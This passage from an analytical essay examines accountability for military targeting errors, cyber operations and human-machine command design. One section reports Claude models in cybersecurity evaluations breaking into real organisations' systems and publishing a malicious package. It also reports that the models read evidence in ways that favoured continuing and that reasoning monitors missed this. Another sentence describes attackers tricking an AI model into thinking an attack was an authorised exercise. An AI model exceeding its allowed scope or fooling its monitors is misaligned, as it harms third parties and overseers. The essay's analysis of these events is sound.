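The part AI played is also unclear. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the unreleased review listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing factor, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had looked into whether AI or other data tools were at fault. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest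 but does not create targets directly. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

#### What the companies have said

Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month. Palantir's statement is hard to test while the Pentagon keeps the evidence. It also covers only faults in the software, which can work exactly as designed and still carry an old error forward quickly.

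That seems the most likely way for Maven to have mattered. If the error was already in the intelligence agency's data, planners could have put the school on a target list using only paper maps. But US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff may have reviewed many of those targets weeks earlier and several at a time, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on the school, but the pace suggests there was little time to check targets again. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error.

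#### The UN findings

In September 2026 a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building US forces had aimed at, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the compound next door. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission described the failure to recognise the school as "beyond mere negligence" and found that US forces had acted recklessly.

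Recklessness would meet the *Galić* standard but not a standard of direct intent, so the ignored warnings are important evidence. If CNN's sources are right, somebody knew of a risk and accepted it. A lost note would point to negligence at most.

The mission cannot try anyone, and its report does not bind the United States. The White House and the State Department both rejected the report. By late November no charge or disciplinary measure over Minab had become public, and the administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

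### Comparing the outcomes

| Incident | Point of loss | Did a machine's output matter? | Highest rank sanctioned | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 (26 dead) | Poor coordination between units and controllers; practice had drifted from the rules | Yes, the identification equipment gave no reliable friendly reply | Lieutenant colonel, among those grounded | Critical records and flying bans of at least three years; no convictions |
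| Patriots, 2003 (3 dead) | Battery out of contact; new precaution combined badly with automatic mode | Yes, decisively | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Kunduz, 2015 (42 dead) | Lost data link; crew and commander each relied on the other | Yes, but the crew set aside a later, correct reading | General | Administrative measures, up to removal from command; no trials |
| Minab, 2026 (at least 156 dead) | Old data about a changed site; missed or ignored warnings | Disputed | None by late November 2026 | None by late November 2026 |

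Accountability failed in three of these incidents without anything people would now call advanced AI. The equipment in the 1994 incident was radios, transponders and radar screens. The Patriot's computer followed rules that engineers had written, with no machine learning. At Kunduz, an aircraft left in a hurry and lost a data link. A ban on AI in targeting would therefore leave most of the points where accountability was lost unchanged.

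Having a person present was not much of a safeguard either. At Kunduz the equipment eventually gave the right answer, but the crew preferred their own. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, people skipped a check that the software had prompted them to make. These two cases complicate the idea that human judgement corrects machines, but they hardly show that machines correct human judgement. The Tornado's crew died because people trusted a computer that was wrong.

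Sanctions followed the two incidents in which people identified the target by eye, but not the Patriot shootings, in which a computer classified it. Investigators may find it easier to blame someone who misidentified a target by eye than someone who chose a setting, but four cases cannot establish this. The incidents also differed in the number of dead, the state of the war, the pressure from families and the attitude of the government of the day, any of which could explain the pattern.

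The selection is also biased. All four incidents are notorious, and all involve American forces, which publish more about their mistakes than many others. Readers cannot learn from them how often changing systems cause wrong strikes, or anything about the occasions when somebody noticed the problem in time. Crootof discusses Minab alongside Kunduz and a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike, so replacing Kunduz with it would leave the 1994 shootings as the only incident in the table with a known sanction.

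## Cyber effects

Unlike the four incidents, the cyber team's action at 09:16 may leave no wreckage for investigators to start from. A burnt-out transformer, an operator's mistake or a bomb could also have stopped the substation, and the harm at the clinic comes 24 minutes later, in a building nobody had targeted.

It was unclear what type of weapon caused the power outage in Caracas on 3 January 2026, which happened while US forces were capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump spoke of turning off the lights, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects", according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). But Venezuela's state power company reported severe damage to two substations, which Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian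 harm, lists as the result of an alleged American strike. CyberScoop found the evidence more ambiguous than the popular story of a precision cyberattack suggests. Outsiders can't tell from it how much of the blackout was caused by code and how much by explosives, so they don't know whether to question a hacker's superior or a pilot's.

### Why cyber effects are hard to trace

NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations, *AJP-3.20*, describes several features that make cyber effects hard to trace. Preparation can take much longer than with ordinary weapons, especially if the target is complex or the attacker wants to stay anonymous. The code can act at once or after a delay that its designers chose. Because networks are connected, interfering with a single router can cause effects at many points around the world. Many operations are likely to be deniable, and some untraceable.

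Long preparation matters because the target can change in the meantime. *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022) contrasts cyber tools with bombs. Engineers can test a bomb on a mock-up, and a satellite may show that the enemy has added concrete to a bunker. An advanced cyber tool, however, works against one particular combination of hardware, software and procedures. A new password can defeat it, and the attacker may see no sign of the change. The tool may also have effects its users did not intend, including on third parties.

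Deniability can help a state escape blame for a cyberattack it carried out, but it can also expose a state to blame for one it didn't. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* recounts that after a huge Venezuelan blackout in 2019, Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack, but most experts blamed decaying infrastructure and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. Code can also outlast the operation, and an adversary can copy it or take it apart and reuse it. JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance* gives this risk as one reason allies keep their tools to themselves.

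Cyber effects have an advantage over bombs because, according to NATO, designers can make them temporary and reversible, and can wait to make that choice until after the code is in place.

### From the substation to the clinic

Suppose State X's team broke into the substation's control system five months before the operation. Five links then connect the break-in to the clinic.

| Link | What someone could foresee | Who could foresee it |
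|---|---|---|
| Break-in, five months earlier | The local grid might change before anyone used the access | The cyber team and its superiors |
| Approval of the power cut | Civilians would share the loss of supply | Anyone who approved it |
| 09:16, the substation stops | Which buildings would lose power | State X's planners, if they had a current map of the grid |
| The clinic switches to its backup | The reserve would be limited | Anyone who knew the clinic was there |
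| 09:40, the backup runs out | It would last 24 minutes | The clinic's staff, and perhaps nobody in either force |

The last row gives State X only a weak excuse. Its planners could have realised that a long power cut exhausts medical backups without knowing the exact figure. Reports put the deaths in the 2019 blackout at 26, including six children, as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. The officer who approved the power cut therefore had good reason to find out what else the substation supplied, and to check again shortly before 09:16 in case a clinic had opened since the break-in.

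The reason for the power cut may also have changed. Suppose the plan combined the power cut with the jammer to silence a single enemy transmitter. Once the software had sent an armed drone to destroy that transmitter, cutting the power might have added very little. The cyber team had two minutes to learn this. But the team belongs to State X and the software to State Y, and nothing in the 09:10 transfer required anyone to tell the team.

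The delay also gave people a chance to prevent the harm. Commander B had three minutes to stop the drone, whereas the cyber team had 24 minutes to restore the power, provided it had made the effect reversible. But the team probably had no news of the clinic. At Kunduz, the firing stopped about 18 minutes after the hospital's call. If the clinic had reached the right headquarters at 09:16 and got an equally slow response, the power would have returned with six minutes to spare. Commander B could have passed on a warning but could not have ordered the team to act. Most of the responsibility for the clinic therefore stays with State X, specifically with whoever approved the power cut without checking and whoever left the team with no way to hear about the consequences.

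### The attack on Viasat's satellite network

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack cut off tens of thousands of customers of KA-SAT, a European satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reconstructs the sequence:

1. An intruder used a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device for secure remote access, to enter the part of the network that staff used to manage it.
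2. At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online.
3. The intruder sent management commands to a large number of household modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in their memory.
4. From about 04:15, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over roughly 45 minutes, and did not try to reconnect.

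The third step used legitimate commands of a kind the network was built to carry out. A log that recorded only the commands might therefore have looked like maintenance, because the problem was who sent them. Viasat found no damage to the modems' electronics and said a factory reset would restore them, but it had still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by the end of March.

The attack also affected Germany, where the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines that had little to do with Ukraine. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) put their total capacity at 11 gigawatts. The Record later wrote that the turbines malfunctioned, but Enercon contradicted this in a statement reprinted by the trade site Evwind. Enercon said the turbines kept generating in automatic mode and grid operators could still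 control them, but technicians had to travel to a turbine to reset it after a fault. Enercon had an interest in reassuring its customers, but the German government also described only disruption to maintenance. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the affected turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Many wind farms had no backup link, which slowed the work.

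Whoever sent the commands could easily have foreseen disruption outside Ukraine, since the affected part of the network served homes and businesses across Europe. They could have foreseen the effect on the wind turbines only if they had known what particular customers used their modems for.

Responsibility for protecting the network was also divided. Viasat had completed its purchase of the business in April 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the previous part-owner Eutelsat, still ran the ground network on Viasat's behalf under a transition agreement. This was a commercial version of the 09:10 transfer, with one company owning the network and another running it day to day. Forrester (2022) reports in *Viasat* that the company's chairman, Mark Dankberg, called this arrangement one of the problems. Viasat's account does not identify who misconfigured the appliance.

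The United Kingdom, the United States and the Council of the EU attributed the attack to Russia on 10 May, 75 days after it happened, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run partly by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The entry also records Russia's repeated denials that it carries out offensive cyber operations. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) condemned Russia the same day and mentioned the wind energy sector, but named no unit or officer. Attribution of this kind identifies which state should answer for an attack, but not who within its chain of command should.

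### Commanders who know the effect but not the method

NATO relies on its members for offensive cyber operations. Under an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA), a NATO commander can request an effect, and a member state may agree to produce it. That state keeps "any form of command or control" over the forces it uses. Defense News' *Here are the problems offensive cyber poses for NATO* (2019) reported that David Bailey, a lawyer at US Army Cyber Command, welcomed the idea but warned that such effects would fall outside the NATO commander's command and control. C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from NATO's centre for the study of command and control, defends the arrangement as a sensible response to states' refusal to hand over these capabilities.

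NATO members have strong reasons not to share details of their cyber tools with allies, and NATO's planners know less about these tools than about members' nuclear weapons. An advanced tool usually depends on a flaw the enemy doesn't know about, and any hint of that flaw lets the enemy fix it. Spies may also be using the flaw to collect intelligence, and an attack through it would probably end that. As a result, according to *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations*, allies may in principle not know which software a member used, what it struck, when, or whether the operation worked.

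The article places formal responsibility for a legally doubtful effect on the state that carried it out, while accepting that other members may be held politically responsible. This is reasonable for the method used to produce the effect, but it understates the responsibility of the commander who requested it. A commander who requests a power cut chooses that effect, and often its time and place. If Commander B had requested the 09:16 outage, B would have to explain why it was worth the risk to people on the same supply. State X would have to explain how its team caused the outage, why the effect extended as far as it did and why nobody reversed it.

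NATO doctrine says commanders should understand the scope of offensive cyber operations and the connections between military and civilian networks, which requires more knowledge than the arrangement gives them. A commander who has this duty but cannot learn the method has more responsibility than ability, which breaks the rule Flemisch and colleagues proposed.

The supplying state could narrow the gap without revealing the flaw. It could tell the commander which services would stop, over what area and for how long, whether its team could reverse the effect, and whom to call if something went wrong. The 2022 article objects that a description of the effect is not enough for allies to judge whether an operation is effective or lawful. This is partly right, because a commander must at least know whether the code can spread by itself to judge how far the harm might travel. But a state could disclose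 that and still keep the flaw secret. The article also suggests that states could share common tools more freely than those tailored to a target, although states seem to classify both.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

In the law of war, "attack" is a technical term. If an operation is an attack, those who plan it must aim only at military objectives, take precautions and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. (An "armed attack", which gives a state the right to defend itself, is a separate idea.)

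States agree that a cyber operation that injures people or destroys things is an attack. They disagree about when an operation without such results counts as an attack, as the legal scholar Michael Schmitt explains in the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020). They also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it is, deleting civilian data could be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. Schmitt thinks NATO left both questions out of its doctrine because they might have prevented agreement.

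More governments have since published positions on the law of cyber operations. By early 2026, 27 of the 32 NATO allies had done so, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration, according to a paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Under these positions, an operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. The status of data remains unsettled, and Kasper and Veersalu caution that a state's silence on an issue does not mean it agrees.

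Whether the Viasat operation, which cut off tens of thousands of customers, was an attack can depend on how "object" and "damage" are defined. It might not have been one if data is not an object and a modem that needs a factory reset is not damaged, but it would be one if having to replace a useless modem counts as damage.

Switching off the substation without physically damaging it still falls under the rules on attacks if injury was a reasonably expected result. That condition is met if the cyber team's planners should have expected patients at the clinic to be hurt when the backup power ran out. The clinic is then relevant both to whether the power cut was an attack and to whether the harm was excessive. Without the word "reasonably", a team could avoid the rules by never looking for a clinic.

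How much indirect harm planners must weigh is also open to argument. Under NATO's doctrine, they compare the total expected incidental loss, meaning civilian death, injury and damage to civilian objects, with the direct military advantage. On that wording, an injured patient would count, but a dark street or a turbine that engineers can't reset remotely probably wouldn't. The test depends on what was expected, not on the number of steps leading to the harm, though State X might argue that the clinic's failed backup was too many steps away from the substation. According to the same doctrine, assessing cascading effects is both particularly important and difficult in cyber operations.

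CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* describes a hypothetical case in which military hackers write self-spreading code to destroy consoles in an enemy command system. They know that other computers have the same flaw as the consoles, so they add a restriction to stop the code from activating on those computers. This precaution also shows that they foresaw the danger, so if it failed, they could hardly claim that harm to civilian computers was unforeseeable.

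Allies can also reach different legal conclusions about the same operation. NATO's doctrine accepts that a cyber operation may violate another state's sovereignty. The United Kingdom entered a reservation because it does not regard sovereignty as a specific rule that a cyber operation can break. Each ally supplies effects according to its own interpretation of the law, so a commander could receive an effect that the supplier considers lawful but the commander's own government does not.

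### A simulation with a live connection

The planners in all these cases need to know what their target is connected to. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that it had been wrong about this in some of its own tests. In these tests, its Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in four incidents the models broke into real organisations' systems.

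According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the connection. A task that would have been harmless in a closed network now had real victims. In the incident where the model's behaviour later concerned Anthropic most, the model published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company that the model had never targeted. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents in July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing.

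A military cyber team could make the same mistake by testing code on a closed copy of an enemy network when the real one has an extra link to a hospital or a neighbouring country. The code and the orders would be unchanged, so a record of the team's own reconfigurations would show no change. The comparison is limited because fixed code can't detect that its surroundings are real, whereas these models had evidence that theirs were, and one eventually stopped for that reason.

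Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that judgement in September after a longer investigation. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' own account of their beliefs. It also agreed to let the evaluator METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

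The revised explanation put more weight on the models' behaviour but did not make the models accountable. Anthropic had already said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, without first working out its partner's share. Two allied states could each do the same after a cyber operation went wrong, but they would need better evidence than a machine's stated reasons. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the incident with the malicious package because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

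## Limits on what a machine may decide without a person

A monitor that judges a machine by its stated reasoning can miss a mistake built into that reasoning. Designers can instead restrict what the machine may do, regardless of its reasoning, and have it refer everything else to a person. Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, developed such a design in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022). It covers teams whose human and machine members continually pass tasks to one another, as a force does when it regroups during an operation. The design suits one state's force under one commander, but several of its assumptions do not hold in a coalition.

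### Someone behind every decision

In January 2022 the English and Scottish law commissions, which review the law for their governments, published their final report on automated vehicles. It rejected graded levels of autonomy as legally meaningless. If a vehicle drives itself, the organisations that supply and maintain its driving system are responsible; otherwise, the driver is. Gillespie expects similar principles to cover weapons and most other teams of people and machines, and condenses them into one requirement, that an enquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

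A role-holder is whoever occupies a post, so the requirement can still be met after a change of command if someone records who held the post and when. In the worked case, tactical control of the strike drones is such a role, and Commander B holds it from 09:10.

Gillespie identifies three problems that machine learning creates for this requirement:

1. The commander's display may learn from its user and adapt. It must still show everything the commander needs to know to accept responsibility. A screen that had learned from Commander A to hide routine substitutions might hide the one at 09:14 from B.
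2. Learning software may choose which unit does a task, so the commander no longer makes that choice and cannot fully predict it. This is the problem at 09:14 if State Y's planning software uses machine learning.
3. A unit may itself learn and change its behaviour. A familiar order then produces an unfamiliar response, and attempts to correct it from above and below can add to the confusion.

Gillespie does not expect commanders to fully understand how a learning system works. A commander can accept a surprising choice if it seems reasonable and the system shows which other options it considered.

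### Five levels and the parts of a node

The design uses an architecture called 4D/RCS, which the US standards institute NIST developed for unmanned vehicles. The name joins NIST's Real-time Control System to a German method that models three dimensions of space plus time, as Albus explains in *4-D/RCS Reference Model Architecture for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. Gillespie works from the later version that Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) set out in *4D/RCS Version 2.0*. It divides a command structure into nodes, each of which may be a person, a machine or a mixture, and Gillespie arranges them in five levels:

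1. The team leader, always a person, sets goals and priorities and resolves conflicts.
2. The interface turns those goals into instructions, shows the leader problems that the lower levels cannot solve, and watches for signs that the leader has too much to do.
3. The task manager, which is software, assigns and reassigns resources. This is the lowest level with an overview of every task.
4. Individual task managers, usually also software, each run one task.
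5. The resources are the people, vehicles and computers that do the work.

Commander B would be at Level 1, B's command screen at Level 2 and State Y's planning software at Level 3. A small program running the jamming task would be at Level 4, with the jammer and the strike drones at Level 5. Information can pass directly up from any level, so B could look at the data behind a drone's task, but orders have to go down through each level in turn.

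Every node contains the same parts. Sensory processing interprets incoming data, and all nodes on the same level share a database. A world model represents the current situation and predicts how different plans would change it. A value judgement function ranks the predictions against the criteria for success, and a behaviour generator turns the chosen plan into orders for the level below. Gillespie would allow machine learning in every part except the behaviour generator, because that is where a decision becomes an action.

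### Authorised power

The behaviour generator also holds the node's limits, which Gillespie calls its authorised power. This is the range of actions the node may take without referring to its superior, and it may take no others. A decision then goes as follows:

1. The node receives a task and criteria for success from its superior, and checks that the task is within its authorised power.
2. The world model predicts the consequences of several plans and compares the resources they need with those available.
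3. The value judgement function ranks the plans.
4. The behaviour generator compares the highest-ranked plan with the node's authorised power. If the plan is within it, the node acts by giving tasks to the level below.
5. If the plan is outside it, the node tries the next plan.
6. If the node may not carry out any of the plans, it puts its part of the system into a safe state and informs its superior. The superior goes through the same steps, so an unsolved problem can rise as far as the team leader.

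Nodes can transfer tasks between themselves only if the level above authorises it. Gillespie leaves open whether task managers may sometimes negotiate transfers directly. This would save the task manager above them some work, but that manager might then plan with units that had already moved to another task.

Under the fifth step, a node that finds any permitted plan carries it out, so the commander may never hear of a better plan that needed approval. Gillespie's remedy is to make certain kinds of critical action trigger an enquiry by the team leader before the node can carry them out, though someone has to decide in advance which kinds these are.

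In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, gives a reason to put the check outside the AI. In a cyberattack on about 30 organisations, disclosed in November 2025, the attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The same deception can defeat a safeguard inside the model, but not a separate mechanism that compares an action with a list.

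The wording of the list also affects how much each limit depends on the software's own assessments. A rule that lets software assign weapons only against empty buildings depends on its assessment of whether a building is empty, while a rule that it may never assign a weapon depends only on knowing which units carry one.

### The 09:14 substitution with limits in place

State Y might have authorised the following powers before the operation. The command screen at Level 2 does not appear because it only passes on referrals.

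| Node | May do alone | Must refer upward |
|---|---|---|
| Commander B (Level 1) | Direct the strike drones within the approved plan | A new target or a different kind of effect |
| Planning software (Level 3) | Replace a unit with another of the same kind | Any substitution that adds a weapon |
| Jamming task manager (Level 4) | Change the timing of the jamming | Loss of the jammer |
| Armed drone and crew (Level 5) | Fly, avoid collisions and return to base | Any strike that B has not approved |

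When the jammer drops out, the jamming task manager reports the loss. The planning software predicts the results of sending the armed drone at once and of waiting ten minutes for another jammer. It ranks the drone first because the drone is faster. The behaviour generator rejects that plan because it adds a weapon, and accepts the plan to wait. Nothing hits the building at 09:17, and jamming resumes at 09:24.

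If no other jammer existed, the software would leave the task undone and inform B. B could not approve the drone, because destroying something is a different kind of effect from jamming it. B would have to ask a superior, and the answer might well take longer than three minutes.

If State Y had instead allowed the software to use any available unit, the strike would have gone ahead within the software's authorised power, and an enquiry could have traced it to whoever wrote that line of the table. The design would have met Gillespie's requirement but protected no one in the building. Gillespie accepts that the burden of safety falls on the person who specifies which decisions a node must refer to a person. Engineers can set firm limits on flying too close to another aircraft, but deciding which substitutions are reasonable also needs lawyers and social scientists. The check also relies on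 accurate labels. If State Y's inventory lists the armed drone as a general-purpose aircraft, the software will not recognise it as a weapon and so will not refer the decision.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) sets a stricter rule, that a model's output may never directly trigger force. The 09:17 strike could still satisfy that rule if the drone's crew released the weapon themselves, believing that somebody else had checked the target. The paper also requires that staff can see which data and rules shaped the output and can reject it. These requirements would have helped the crew more.

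Another weakness is that Gillespie lets the next level up temporarily change a node's limits if its predictions allow it. When that level is software, one program can widen another's limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a scheme that checks each action by an AI agent against signed legal instruments before the agent carries it out. An agent cannot pass on more authority than it holds. A learning component can tighten the limits but not loosen them, so any wider permission needs a person's approval.

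*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes that a system's permissions should shrink as its evidence gets weaker. For example, State Y might let a drone propose a strike while two sensors agree on the target's location, but only let it observe if one of them fails.

### How many referrals one commander can handle

Referring decisions to a person works only if the person has time to consider them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the planning software makes 40 reassignments an hour and refers 5% of them to Commander B. If the force grows and the software makes 2,000 an hour at the same rate of referral, the load becomes:

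40 × 0.05 = 2 referrals an hour

2,000 × 0.05 = 100 referrals an hour, or one every 36 seconds

If B spends three minutes on each referral, two referrals an hour take six minutes. A hundred an hour would take 300 minutes, which is full-time work for five officers. Cutting referrals back to two an hour would mean referring only 0.1% of reassignments, so the software would have to decide the other 98 difficult cases each hour without a person.

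The smaller load is harder to handle than its average suggests. If referrals arrive at random, the chance that another will arrive during the three minutes B spends on one is about 10% at the smaller load and more than 99% at 100 an hour. In combat, referrals would probably arrive in clusters, since one burst of enemy jamming can disable many units at once.

Gillespie's interface would detect the overload and suggest ways for B to reduce it, though reading the suggestions would add to B's work. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) is stricter and treats human review as an option only while a qualified reviewer can finish it before the deadline. At one referral every 36 seconds, B would not count as a reviewer for most of them. Blycha and colleagues set a separate limit on the rate of referrals. When referrals exceed it, their scheme reduces what the agents may do or requires a second approver. The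 scheme also records each approval against a named person, which makes a careless approval traceable but does not improve the quality of the review.

Reducing what the machines may do protects people near the target, but it can leave the force's own troops without support, so whoever sets the rate has to decide which tasks stop first.

### Where the hierarchy breaks down

Gillespie's design assumes one team leader. The worked case formally has one at any moment, but B receives the 09:14 referral only if somebody has redirected the software's messages from A's screen. One of Gillespie's examples, however, is a planetary rover with two leaders, a controller on Earth and a visiting astronaut. Gillespie assumes that protocols will stop the controller from sending instructions while the astronaut is in charge, but those protocols are the difficult part of a military handover.

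A leader may also have to run an individual task, and so occupy Levels 1 and 4 at once. Gillespie admits that this does not fit an ideal hierarchy. One suggestion is to set up a temporary surrogate chain of command while the leader attends to something more urgent. This arrangement would need a record of who was in charge and for how long.

Every node is also supposed to report to one superior. But the strike drones report to both B and State Y, and the planning software, which the 09:10 transfer left out, may report to an officer at State Y's headquarters. If so, a referral would go to that officer, who can change the software's limits but may know little about the strike, and not to B, who can stop the drone.

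Each node's limits depend on its position in a fixed hierarchy, but reconfiguration puts a different machine in the same position. For example, an armed drone might replace a jammer. If permissions belong to the position, the drone inherits an approval that a person gave to the jammer. If they belong to the machine, the drone may keep permission to strike from an earlier mission. It would be safer to let the drone act only when its own limits and those of the position both allow it.

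*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, under which a machine never inherits authority. Software builds the authority for each action at the moment of execution, using conditions it can observe then. If it cannot observe one of them, the action stops. At 09:14, the conditions might have included an approval for an armed effect and a recent check of the building, and the drone would have had neither. The drawback is that losing a data link can also halt lawful actions, so an enemy who knew this could stop the force by jamming the link.

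The assumption of a single owner is the hardest to repair. Nodes on the same level share a database, but State X will not let State Y's software read everything its cyber team knows. The task manager is meant to have an overview of all tasks, yet in the worked case nobody has an overview of both the power cut and the drone strike. Oktenli warns that a control that checks actions one at a time cannot detect harm that builds up over a sequence. The two states could each respect every limit and still strike a transmitter that had already lost power.

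Blycha and colleagues propose that each of two states register its own systems and sign an agreement recording its restrictions on how the other may use them. Software on both sides then applies the same version of the agreement. For designated kinds of engagement, officers whose controls are separately administered must all approve before anyone can use force. For everything else, the scheme detects a disagreement between the two sides only after the action.

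Joint approval helps most when the approvers rely on different evidence. Blycha and colleagues note that the chance of an unlawful act passing several independent safeguards is the product of its chances of passing each. If three safeguards each miss 10% of such acts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But if all three rely on the same wrong coordinates from State X's surveillance drone, they will tend to fail together, and the true figure could be close to 10%.

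### Counting what people answer for but do not do

Engineers can use function allocation, the division of a team's work between people and machines, to find mismatches between authority and responsibility before an accident reveals them. *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation* (Canellas and Haga, 2015) applied this method to weapons. Analysts list the functions a team must perform, note who or what performs each and who will be held responsible for it, and count those that a machine performs but a person is responsible for.

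In an invented breakdown, the 09:17 strike has six functions. The planning software performs four of them. It detects that the jammer is gone, lists replacements, chooses one and assigns it to the target. The drone's crew performs the other two, aiming and firing. People answer for all six, so the four that the software performs are mismatched. If State Y required B to make the choice whenever the replacement is armed, three functions would be mismatched.

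That small fall understates the improvement, because choosing a weapon matters far more than noticing a lost jammer. A weighted count would be better, though people would disagree about the weights. The count also falls by the same amount if B approves everything without reading it. It therefore shows where to look for breaches of Flemisch's rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, but someone must still check whether the person has the time and information to do the job.

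The method also guards against the common design habit of automating whatever technology allows and leaving the rest to people. People are then often left to watch the machine for rare failures, which they do badly. Moving functions back and forth between people and machines during an operation can ease the workload, but it makes the team harder for its human members to predict.

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, published a broader set of checks in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021). The report lists 565 possible risks, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It phrases each risk as a question and sorts the questions into 13 dimensions to consider before handing a decision to a machine.

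| Dimension | What a force should ensure |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Developers and users mean the same things by the same terms |
| Continuity of legal accountability | A person is legally accountable at every moment |
| Degree of autonomy | Users can adjust how much the system does alone |
| Necessity of autonomy | The military advantage justifies the added risk |
| Command and control | People keep control, and the system can detect and stop unintended behaviour |
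| Protected persons and objects | The system can identify them and does not intentionally harm them unlawfully |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Records show where data, software and hardware came from |
| Operational audit logs | Records show inputs, actions and outcomes |
| Human-machine teaming | People exercise judgement, particularly over force |
| Test and evaluation adequacy | Tests reflect the expected conditions as far as practicable |
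| Autonomy training and education | Everyone involved understands the system well enough to meet their responsibilities |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | The mission stays within the time and area that its risk assessment assumed |
| Civil and natural rights | Uses other than lethal weapons safeguard rights and limit bias |

Stumborg and colleagues wanted buyers to turn the questions into testable contract requirements and commanders to use them as a checklist before an operation. The dimension on legal accountability closely fits the worked case because it calls for no gaps in accountability during fast-moving operations. But at one minute a question, going through all 565 would take almost nine and a half hours.

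A force could mark the questions whose answers depend on which units are combined, and ask only those again after a change. Even ten such questions would take ten minutes, so either software would have to answer them or the substitution would have to wait.

### How long people need to take back control

Most of the evidence on taking over from a machine comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. They measured takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Data from four vehicle manufacturers gave a mean of 1.14 seconds, so takeover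 times in experiments and on real roads can differ considerably.

Some responses take much longer than average, so a system that allowed everyone the mean time would leave many drivers too little. Heavy traffic and demanding distractions tend to slow responses. More time helps only up to a point, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need in the circumstances and adding a margin.

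Commander B's three minutes are longer than these figures, but the tasks are hardly comparable. A driver's first touch of the brake only begins the takeover, and the danger is usually visible through the windscreen. B would have to learn that a substitution had occurred, find the approved plan, establish what was in the building and reach the drone's crew. The driving studies support adapting the deadline to the person and the situation, but they can't be used to set its length for targeting.

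Long periods of successful automation can make the delay much longer. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they were too detached from the flying to recover. A commander who receives two referrals an hour could become similarly detached, so reducing the load too far is also risky.

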